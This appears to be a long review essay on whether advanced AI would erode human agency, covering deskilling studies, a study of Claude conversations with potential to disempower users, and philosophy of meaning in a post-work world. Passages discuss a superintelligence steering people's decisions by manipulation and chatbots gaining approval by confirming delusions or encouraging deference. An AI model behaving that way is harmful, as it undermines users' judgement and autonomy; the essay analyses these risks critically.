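Their remedy is to make protecting agency a separate aim for AI. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to her, where a goal's value depends on how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. This improves on empowerment in one respect, since a choice of 32 shades of paint would add very little to her agency. But they take the term "non-domination" from Pettit and use it to mean having several valuable goals to choose from, which a generous master could allow a slave.

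With a simple sum, a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, the paper's formula multiplies the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. As written, the formula fails when a goal is lost completely, because the penalty then multiplies zero. Suppose a woman's goals of travelling, making music and having children have values of 5, 5 and 2, for a total of 12. If an AI raises the value of travelling to 12 but makes having children impossible, the new total is 12 + 5 + 0 = 17. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would fix this, but somebody would still have to decide what each goal was worth to her.

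A co-author posted a summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. A reader objected that wanting to keep one's options is itself a human value, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to protect agency too. The co-author answered that other aims would erode agency unless agency took priority, and that human values are too flexible to resist that pressure. The reader's objection seems right for an AI that has learned what people value, including how they want their values to change, but the co-author's worry applies better to an AI that seeks approval from one request to the next.

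The paper also argues that AI should increasingly be responsible for protecting people's agency, because people won't be able to foresee how an AI's actions affect their future choices. As a practical start, it suggests that AI check its actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That might work well, but by Pettit's standard people would still have a master, even if the master was kind and understood freedom well.

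### Decisions that an AI foresees or carries out

Mitelut and colleagues also treat prediction as a threat to agency. They cite brain-scanning studies in which researchers could predict, several seconds in advance and better than chance, which of two buttons someone would press. They suggest that an AI able to predict people's choices with more than, say, 30% accuracy could be said to pre-empt their agency. This cannot be the right test, because a random guess between two buttons is correct half the time, and people who have been married for years can often predict what their spouse will order for dinner without taking the choice away.

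*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues, by contrast, that an AI does not take over a decision by foreseeing it or carrying it out. The laws of physics already govern and carry out everything people do, yet people still make decisions. Similarly, a computer must do what a program specifies, or it is not running that program. An AI acting on someone's behalf must likewise find out what she would decide, which it cannot do without in some way consulting how she decides.

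An earlier version of the argument, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), considers an AI that shows someone a proof of what she is about to do. She can make the proof wrong by refusing to do it. Several readers thought this missed the danger. One replied that a superintelligence would not show her the proof. It would instead work backwards from a target decision and tell her whatever would lead her to make it. Another compared the superintelligence to someone who controls whether water boils by putting the kettle on a lit stove, even though he doesn't direct the individual molecules.

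The comparison with physics fails here because an AI, unlike physics, may have a preference about whether the man sells his farm. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, another LessWrong discussion, describes an extreme case in which an AI arranges things so that a person sips his water at 10:04:22 and not three seconds later, because that is very slightly better. The writer calls this a total loss of human control, "though not necessarily a loss of human agency". The drinker still acts for his own reasons, but the AI has chosen those reasons. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a superintelligence could adopt non-coercion as an aim. People would then depend on it to keep that aim.

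The 2024 post answers that a thoroughly manipulated person is no longer the same decision-maker, so the AI has not obtained her decision. This helps only if there is some way to tell which decisions are really hers, and the 2025 post tries to construct one. It starts with every life story a person might have had, under every possible set of influences. Each story depends partly on luck and on other people, but the whole collection depends only on what the person is like, so nothing an AI does in the actual world can alter it. The post then discards the stories in which something overwrites her mind or a brilliant swindler controls her. The remaining stories contain no superintelligence, or only mild and harmless improvements in her ability to think. Her decisions across these stories, taken together, are the standard for which decisions are legitimately hers. The versions of her in the stories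 mostly decide which stories count and how to combine them.

This definition is circular, because her judgement helps to select the stories that define her judgement. The author acknowledges this and hopes that the process settles on a stable answer. The construction also resembles Conitzer's council on the preferences of ants, but it is easier to defend. It changes the person much less, since an adult who has had a few more years to think is still recognisably the same person.

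A more serious problem, which the author accepts, is that the person in the stories might exist only in the AI's imagination. Suppose the AI examines thousands of lives the man with the farm might have led, finds that he sells it in nearly all of them, and sells it. In a sense he is still the author of the decision, but he has no influence over it. The actual man could have pleaded, argued or locked the gate without changing the outcome, so his empowerment over the farm is zero. The construction could be more useful as a check on an AI that also waits for the man's answer, since a large gap between what he says and what he would have said in those other lives would suggest manipulation.

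A reader of the 2025 post raised a simpler worry, that people would defer to the AI and never develop the skill of deciding. Controlling one's short-term urges is a skill, and people who never practise it will be bad at it. The author replied that the post addressed a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary for arranging their own influence. This reply does not answer the objection. The man learns to make decisions in the imagined lives without a superintelligence because he has to, but in his actual life he may never have to, as Danaher feared. Researchers have begun to measure whether people who rely on AI lose skills in this way. The man could then have an AI that never manipulates him and would keep or sell the farm as he asked, and still be unable to work out which he wanted.

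## Do people become passive when AI does the work?

The man with the farm is imaginary, but many people already work with machines that do part of their job better than they do, and researchers have measured the effects on some of them. Most of the studies look for one of two changes. People may lose a skill, or never acquire it, and so do worse when the machine is off. Or they may keep their abilities but let the machine decide because asking it is easier. People can lose a skill without handing over any decisions, as when someone who uses a calculator forgets long division.

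### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark anything suspicious on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

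Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021, in a trial that used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

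That is a startling fall for such experienced doctors in so short a time, but lost skill may not explain all of it. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be a return to normal after a lucky spell. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

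The results with the AI switched on were also odd. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was higher than their unaided rate at the time but no higher than their rate before they had any AI. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that trials showing better detection with AI may partly be comparing it with doctors whom the AI has made worse.

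The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study. The nearest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Unlike the earlier study, the Norwegian one measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the first and last figures were practically the same. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%, so the AI neither helped nor harmed them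 much.

The Norwegian study wasn't randomised, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), so it could have missed a modest loss. Taken at face value, though, its confidence intervals exclude a loss as large as the central Polish estimate. Two further studies point away from lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection held up over three years of AI use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later work, though the study included only six doctors.

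The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but still knew how to recognise an adenoma. People who always had the AI would never be able to recover in this way, although they would also have less need to.

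### Learning with an AI that knows the answer

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning a skill, unlike the doctors, who already had theirs. They recruited 52 programmers and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

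The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15%, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The gap was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The group with AI didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, had found in an earlier study of Claude users that AI could speed up some tasks by 80%.

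Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. They found six patterns, with very different results:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
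| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These scores average about 51% when weighted by the number of people in each group, so the group without AI must have averaged roughly two-thirds. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore learned about as much as people without AI. The four who kept asking the AI to fix errors took the longest and learned the least, so spending more time on the task didn't ensure that they learned more. Trying to understand the code seems to have helped, even when the AI had written it.

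However, the groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. People who ask an AI to explain its code may also learn more from any other source. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what the programmers would have known after a year of using Trio.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble stopping people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. The participants were paid and had a reason to finish quickly, but the same is true of most people at work.

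*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports similar effects in randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had the AI, but without it they did worse and were more likely to give up. Giving up is closer to passivity than a low quiz score is. Liu thinks AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less experience of working through difficulty. The trials were short and don't show whether the habit lasts or spreads to other parts of life.

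*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to ask it for help, and then without it again. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final round. They may have differed from the others in some way the first round didn't reveal. The effect of cost is still relevant to the benign AI scenario, where expert help would presumably be nearly free.

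None of this establishes that AI is eroding skills across society, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why that is hard to find out. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only on a small scale. AI companies have vast records of use, but these show what people produced with AI, not what they could have done alone.

### Asking an AI what to do

Company records are more useful for studying how people hand over judgement, because the conversations include the request. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values.

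This sense of empowerment has little to do with empowerment measured in bits. A prisoner with very few options could count as empowered if he understood his situation and acted on his values. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count as disempowerment, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI models rate this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential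 to distort beliefs. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

In some of the conversations, people repeatedly asked the AI what to write to someone they were attracted to. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying, and they appeared to send what it wrote with little or no change. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, but most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the AI.

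In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Mitelut and his co-authors worried that an AI aiming for approval would erode people's agency. The ratings lend that worry some support, since they suggest that an AI could win approval this way. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply have a strong desire to defer.

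All these figures depend on AI models' judgements of single conversations. The main model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. There is also no comparison with what people would have done without AI, and many people ask a friend what to text back and some of them regret it.

An aligned superintelligence should not confirm people's delusions, which is the most common severe problem now. People might still hand over their decisions, and might do so more often as the advice improved. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, a man could remain fully empowered even if an AI wrote every letter he sent to his wife, provided it knew his values perfectly. The definition would not cover the passivity Danaher fears, in which people live well but no longer work out for themselves what to do.

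### Go after AlphaGo

AI has been better than professional players at the board game Go since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that professional players got better and more inventive afterwards.

The researchers examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position they had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own best move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the one the person played. The score for a human move is

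quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move)

with both chances in per cent. A move as good as KataGo's scores 100, and a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by three percentage points scores 97. Scores changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. After 2016 these moves started to come earlier, even though the growing number of old games to repeat should make them come later each year. The gap in quality between new and familiar moves also shrank. Before AlphaGo, a new move was worth about 0.61 points less than a familiar one, on average, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11,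 which left a gap of 0.09. A gain of half a point or a point is small for one move, but it can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked separately at the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the one KataGo recommended. These improved too. Players also improved in moves 21 to 50, when 99% of games already differ from every earlier game, and in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the machine's recommended line. Memorised openings can't explain all of these gains. Players seem to have learned something general from the machines, as did the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions.

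The study had no comparison group, because AlphaGo's arrival affected every professional at once. But after 66 years of little improvement, a sudden rise just then is unlikely to be a coincidence. The study covers only professionals and measures how well they play, not how much they enjoy it. Lee said AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he "must study Go more".

Chess players have had longer to adjust to superior machines. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People still play chess in clubs, at tournaments and online, so a superior machine doesn't make everyone give up an activity.

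### Why a game differs from a hospital

People play Go and chess because they want to. A player who stops enjoying the game can quit without letting anyone down, so those who remain mostly have a reason to improve. A doctor or programmer has to get the work done whether or not she enjoys it, so a machine that does it for her is much more attractive.

The rules also forbid players to use a machine during a game, so a player who let one do all her thinking while she studied would soon start to lose. No such rule protects a doctor's skill, and if AI finds more adenomas, a patient could fairly object to a doctor who turned it off to keep in practice.

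Players also want to beat other people, and the existence of a stronger program doesn't settle which of two human players will win. By contrast, a patient doesn't care which doctor would have found the adenoma unaided, and someone with a broken website only wants it fixed.

Competitive programming falls between the two, since it uses a valuable working skill but some of its contests forbid AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open practice and contest site with no enforced ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. One pattern of practice was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached the ICPC or the IOI, two elite competitions. The paper favours the explanation that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to add to their practice and excludes those who let it replace practice. If so, a ban shows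 who has the skill but doesn't necessarily help anyone else acquire it. Another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't favour, is that a contest without AI gives people a reason to keep learning.

### How far this carries over to superintelligence

Very little of this evidence applies directly to advanced AI. The colonoscopy AI does one narrow job, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study used GPT-4o, which later systems have far surpassed. The experiments lasted from about an hour to a few years. Go is the only one of these activities in which the machine was plainly better than every human, and the rules there reserved a place for people.

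The more general finding, that people learn less when something else does the thinking for them, probably does carry over, because it depends on how much people practise, not on how clever the AI is. A better AI would leave people fewer mistakes to catch and fewer reasons to try the work themselves first. But it could also be a far better teacher that noticed when a student was about to learn something and held back the answer. Liu describes current systems as short-sighted collaborators that hardly ever refuse to help, which is a choice their makers could change. The workers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies who used AI against instructions might not have welcomed an AI that refused to help.

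In the benign AI scenario, losing a skill would also matter less. Most of these studies define skill loss as performing worse without the AI. If a reliable AI is always available, the patient gets an excellent examination whether or not any doctor could have done it alone. Skill loss would still matter to anyone trying to keep humans in authority over AI, because finding errors is a large part of checking an AI's work, and Shen and Tamkin saw the widest gap in that skill. It would also matter if people lost the ability to work out what they wanted, which none of these experiments tested over years.

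The studies also didn't track what people did with the effort they saved. A doctor who no longer searches for adenomas might spend longer talking to her patients, learn the cello, or leave even her everyday decisions to an AI. Danaher accepts that people can lose one use for their agency without harm if they find another, so a worse score on an old task can't show that a person has become passive. The Go players had a reason to keep practising even if nobody needed their moves. Whether people could find such reasons for most of what they do depends on what makes an activity worth doing.

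## Can a life be meaningful when nothing one does is needed?

Vitalik Buterin, creator of the blockchain Ethereum, and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, debated in 2024 whether it would be bad to live in the care of far superior minds. Buterin said that even if AI killed nobody and no tyrant got hold of it, people would be "relegated to being pets", with no say in the future path of the universe. Wiblin replied that he had enjoyed his childhood, when his parents gave him a safe place to play even though he didn't really understand what they were doing. He said going back to that might feel "a little bit infantilising", but he could see himself adjusting to it.

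Buterin thought many people would rather live a harsh life as a lion than a peaceful one as a sheep. He pointed to people who make ten million dollars and don't retire. Wiblin suspected that such people get into the news, while those who are happy with a quiet family life don't. Buterin accepted that the preference varies a lot between people.

A poll could settle how many lions there are, but Wiblin and Buterin also use different standards to judge a life. Wiblin cares mostly about how it would feel to live it, and Buterin about what the person could change, so they could agree on every fact about the future and still judge a life in it differently. Buterin also treats having a say and being useful as the same thing, but a shareholder who votes has a say in a company that doesn't need his work.

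Childhood differs from the benign AI scenario because it ends. Much of a child's play is practice for adult life, and children look forward to growing up. Wiblin adds that "our work has been done", because people built the machines that took over, but that describes retirement. The newsletter The AI Philosopher objects to both comparisons, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has also used. It argues that children will work one day and retired people already have, so both take a turn at supporting others, whereas people who never worked would be freeloaders. But freeloading is unfair because somebody else has to do more. If machines do everything and have no interests of their own, nobody is burdened. People might still wish they had something to give, and no amount of care from machines would satisfy that wish.

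### When leisure loses its point too

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. He distinguishes two ways the world could fully or partly reach this condition.

In shallow redundancy, machines do every paid job better and more cheaply than people. Chace, in his review of the book, mentions possible exceptions, such as jobs where customers want a conscious being to serve them, though people would lose those too if machines became conscious. Everyone would still have hobbies, friends and gardens. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy nature, food, games and conversation could cope with shallow redundancy. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton finds this part of the book especially persuasive in his review, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024).

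In deep redundancy, unpaid activities such as exercise, study, shopping, gardening and hunting for antiques also lose their point. Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could edit knowledge straight into their brains. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that many activities people value for their own sake have a large practical component. Someone who says she runs for the love of it may run less often once running no longer benefits her heart.

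Bostrom extends the argument to raising children. A superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, and he thinks you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes this passage but also mentions an exception, which is that no parent would trade a drawing from their child for a better one made by a machine.

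Deep redundancy depends on much more than the benign AI scenario assumes. AI could surpass everyone at research and planning for years while people still had to exercise to get fit. The argument about parents also treats them as providing a service that someone else could provide better. That is fair for vaccinations, but a five-year-old who wakes from a nightmare usually wants her own mother. Bostrom could answer that a child raised from birth by a machine would want the machine. Perhaps so, but it would be odd to describe parents' loss of their relationship with a child as the loss of a chore.

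### Five defences against futility

Bostrom offers "five rings of defence". The simplest is pleasure, since life in his utopia could feel better than anything people experience now. Another is richer experience. People with enhanced minds could appreciate music or quantum physics in ways nobody can today. Pleasure and appreciation need only a receptive mind, so a person could have both while lying in bed. Bostrom therefore adds activities that people do for their own sake.

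Artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts for the sake of pursuing it. People already climb Everest, for example, although nobody needs them to. Bostrom's remaining defence is "sociocultural entanglement", meaning that relationships and traditions can give people reasons to do things themselves, such as caring for someone they love or making a present by hand.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges the answers by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who only wants to avoid artificial bliss can read great books. Someone who wants the possibility of failure can climb Everest, even though a helicopter would be quicker, because riding in a helicopter isn't climbing. Someone who insists on making a difference to others is harder to satisfy. One proposal is that Anna pledges to be sad unless Ben reaches the summit. Ben then has to climb to keep her from being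 sad, and Anna also does some good by giving him a purpose.

The reviewer understandably finds this gimmicky, since Anna is sad only so that Ben can cheer her up, and they would probably call it off if either of them thought about it for long. Rituals and remembrance are better examples. A robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother hoped her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope. In these cases, who does the thing is part of the result, so an AI cannot produce the same result more efficiently.

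Thaddeus Metz, whose theory of meaning Bostrom discusses at length, holds that a meaningful life is directed towards what is good and also produces something of value. On this view, people in deep utopia would fall short because their efforts would produce nothing that machines couldn't supply. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with more opportunity to do so than people have now, and he develops a theory on which that can be enough for a meaningful life.

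As Hammerton points out, Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes another reviewer, who felt cheated when the long-awaited answer gave way to "an abrupt oops, out of time". Bostrom does at least show that deep utopia would be meaningless only if meaning requires people to produce value, which is still disputed.

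### A life of games

Decades before *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Bernard Suits had argued that a life of artificial purposes would be the best life there is. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines a game by four conditions:

1. The players try to bring about something that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball lying in a hole.
2. They use only means that the rules allow.
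3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
4. The players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

Suits's shorter definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The fourth condition separates games from other inefficient activities. Someone who walks to work because the buses are on strike faces an obstacle, but does not walk for the sake of the obstacle.

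In Suits's utopia, machines provide all goods on demand, nobody has psychological troubles, and scientists have answered every question. One character still wants to build houses, and can, as long as he doesn't mind that nobody needs them. Another still wants to make discoveries, and can, as long as he doesn't look up the answers, much as people do a crossword without turning to the solution. Suits thinks all useful work is for the sake of activities like these. People work to get rid of problems, and if they succeeded completely, they would need something worth doing that didn't depend on having problems to solve.

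Suits has the Grasshopper, who has been defending this utopia, foresee an unhappy end to it. The builders and scientists decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses made by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again, and then they ban the machines. Eventually everyone forgets that carpentry and science were games, and both become necessary work again. Suits evidently saw that people might give up utopia in order to be needed.

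John Danaher, who worried that automation would turn people into moral patients, took Suits's side in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He compares two good futures. In a cyborg utopia, people use technology to upgrade their bodies and minds so that they can keep up with machines and go on solving real problems. In a virtual utopia, they leave those problems to machines and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits with low practical stakes. The word "virtual" is slightly misleading, because much of this could happen on a football pitch or in a pottery studio.

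Danaher finds the cyborg utopia appealing because it would preserve the kinds of achievement people value now. But he thinks it might also preserve the competition and drudgery of work, and that it could make people dependent on whoever controlled the technology inside them. It may also be a long way off. He prefers the virtual utopia, where people could still develop skills, make friends and show courage or generosity. Someone playing a game forms plans, acts on them and takes the blame for losing, so games would exercise some of the agency he feared would go unused. They would exercise moral agency less, since a goalkeeper has to be honest and considerate but is rarely responsible for anyone's life.

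The Astral Codex Ten review doubts that sport would survive. If an AI could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, weightlifting contests would mainly test who could stick to the perfect training plan. If people had artificial bodies, the best body would win. These changes would spoil sport for spectators and for people who hope to be champions, but most people who enter a marathon already know they won't win. They want to finish, or to be faster than last year. The professional Go players who improved after AlphaGo also knew that a machine would always beat them.

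### What might be lost

A life of games may be absorbing without being meaningful. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf writes that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". On her view, a person has to love something worth loving and engage with it actively. Someone who devotes her life to caring for a goldfish may be perfectly happy, but Wolf doubts that a goldfish deserves that much devotion.

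Bostrom discusses a similar case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A man called Peer has rewired his brain so that he takes great joy in carving perfect chair legs, even after making hundreds of thousands of them. As Chace explains, technology could in this way stop people from feeling bored, but it couldn't stop such a life from being boring. Peer is attracted to his work, but the work doesn't merit that attraction.

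Wolf's view doesn't require anyone to be needed. A person who spends years studying Bach engages with something of great worth, though neither Bach nor his music depends on her. But many projects, such as nursing, engineering and campaigning for prisoners, are worthwhile because they benefit people. Once machines can produce those benefits anyway, a person who keeps doing the work by hand may be closer to the goldfish keeper than to the student of Bach. So on Wolf's view, deep utopia would leave plenty of meaning for people who love music, nature or one another, but less for those whose lives revolve around solving other people's problems.

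In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought someone in a tank isn't brave, kind or witty.

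The refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, nearly half chose to stay. The example is still a problem for Bostrom's defence from pleasure, but it is much less of a problem for games, because a chess player really plays chess against a real opponent and knows that nothing else depends on the game.

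Nozick also described a less famous device that is more relevant to benign AI, a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. It removes the objection that people in the tank achieve nothing, since the novel gets written and the friend gets help. Nozick still objected, writing that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". An AI that did everything people wanted done would be much like a result machine. But his objection applies only as far as people let the AI act for them, and they could still choose to write their own novels.

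Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, complains in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) about the place of humanity as a whole in the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its human citizens live for about four hundred years in health and plenty, while superintelligent machines called Minds run everything important. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan leads the army and wins the battle, and the children are, in Yudkowsky's words, "just along for the ride". Musk used the same phrase in 2019 to make a similar future sound attractive.

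To isolate what bothers him, Yudkowsky asks people to imagine the Culture with the same wealth, health and freedom but without the Minds. If they would prefer that version, the Minds are a drawback, even if it is one worth accepting. He doesn't mind greater intellects existing elsewhere in the universe, but he objects to sharing a "playing field" with them. The Minds don't need the humans, he writes, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He doesn't think it would help if the Minds gave humans small jobs that the Minds could do better.

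One of his readers replied that people would still be useful, because one can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. Another gave the example of a Mind that can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person who can make one of either. If the Mind splits its year equally and the person makes a widget, together they produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Without the person there would be one widget fewer, so strictly speaking the person is needed, but only for one item in 1,501. The second reader added that the resources that support the person could support another Mind instead, and two Minds would produce twice as much as one. A benign AI wouldn't make that swap, but a contribution of less than a tenth of one per cent probably isn't what anybody means by being needed.

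People might prefer Yudkowsky's imagined Culture without Minds because they want to decide their own future, because they want their work to matter, or because they dislike being outclassed, and the thought experiment does not separate these reasons. What he calls the role of main character also belongs to humanity as a whole rather than to most individuals. Nearly everyone alive today has no noticeable effect on the course of history, yet many of them lead meaningful lives. If the Minds took over, a bus driver in Leeds would no longer belong to a species that directs its own future. She might care about that a great deal, or she might never have thought about it. As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposes that people gradually grow into Minds themselves, but a reader pointed out that whoever grew fastest would overshadow everyone else.

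### Meaning without a future

Some people fear that life in a perfect world would be empty because there would be nothing left to hope for. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who imagines enormous wealth but "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". Hanania disagrees with her, and so would the writer David Chapman, who thinks living for the future was always a mistake.

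Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, borrows the word "eucatastrophe" for a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He argues that people often look for meaning outside their actual lives, such as in a spiritual realm or the future, and so overlook what is happening around them. In his view, "Meaning is only ever right here and right now," and hope is a way of avoiding the present. On this view, if superintelligence left people with nothing to hope for, they would lose a habit that never gave them meaning and could still find meaning in the present.

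Chapman doesn't think the end of work would destroy meaning either. He believes that work is meaningful only to a minority, and that many of the rest enjoy their coworkers' company more than the job. An improved kind of village life could offer that company without the tedium. People would lose some meanings, but that happens all the time, and new ones replace them.

The last point resembles a remark by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless, yet people today don't see their lives that way. The philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes this in an essay for Life & Letters (2026) that asks whether automation will bring an irreparable loss of value. The example is less reassuring than Amodei suggests. People who stopped hunting took up farming, building and medicine, and others relied on that work too. History therefore shows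 that people can replace one useful activity with another, but it provides no test of whether nearly everyone could do without useful activities altogether.

This objection doesn't apply to Chapman's argument, because he doesn't say that new uses will turn up. Some religious traditions go further and discourage attachment to purpose itself. Bayesian Investor, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), considers this a better answer than Bostrom's main ones and wonders why Bostrom mentions it only briefly. A person who no longer wanted a purpose couldn't suffer from not having one. But the same might be true of someone whom an AI had talked out of wanting anything, so it matters how a person stops wanting a purpose.

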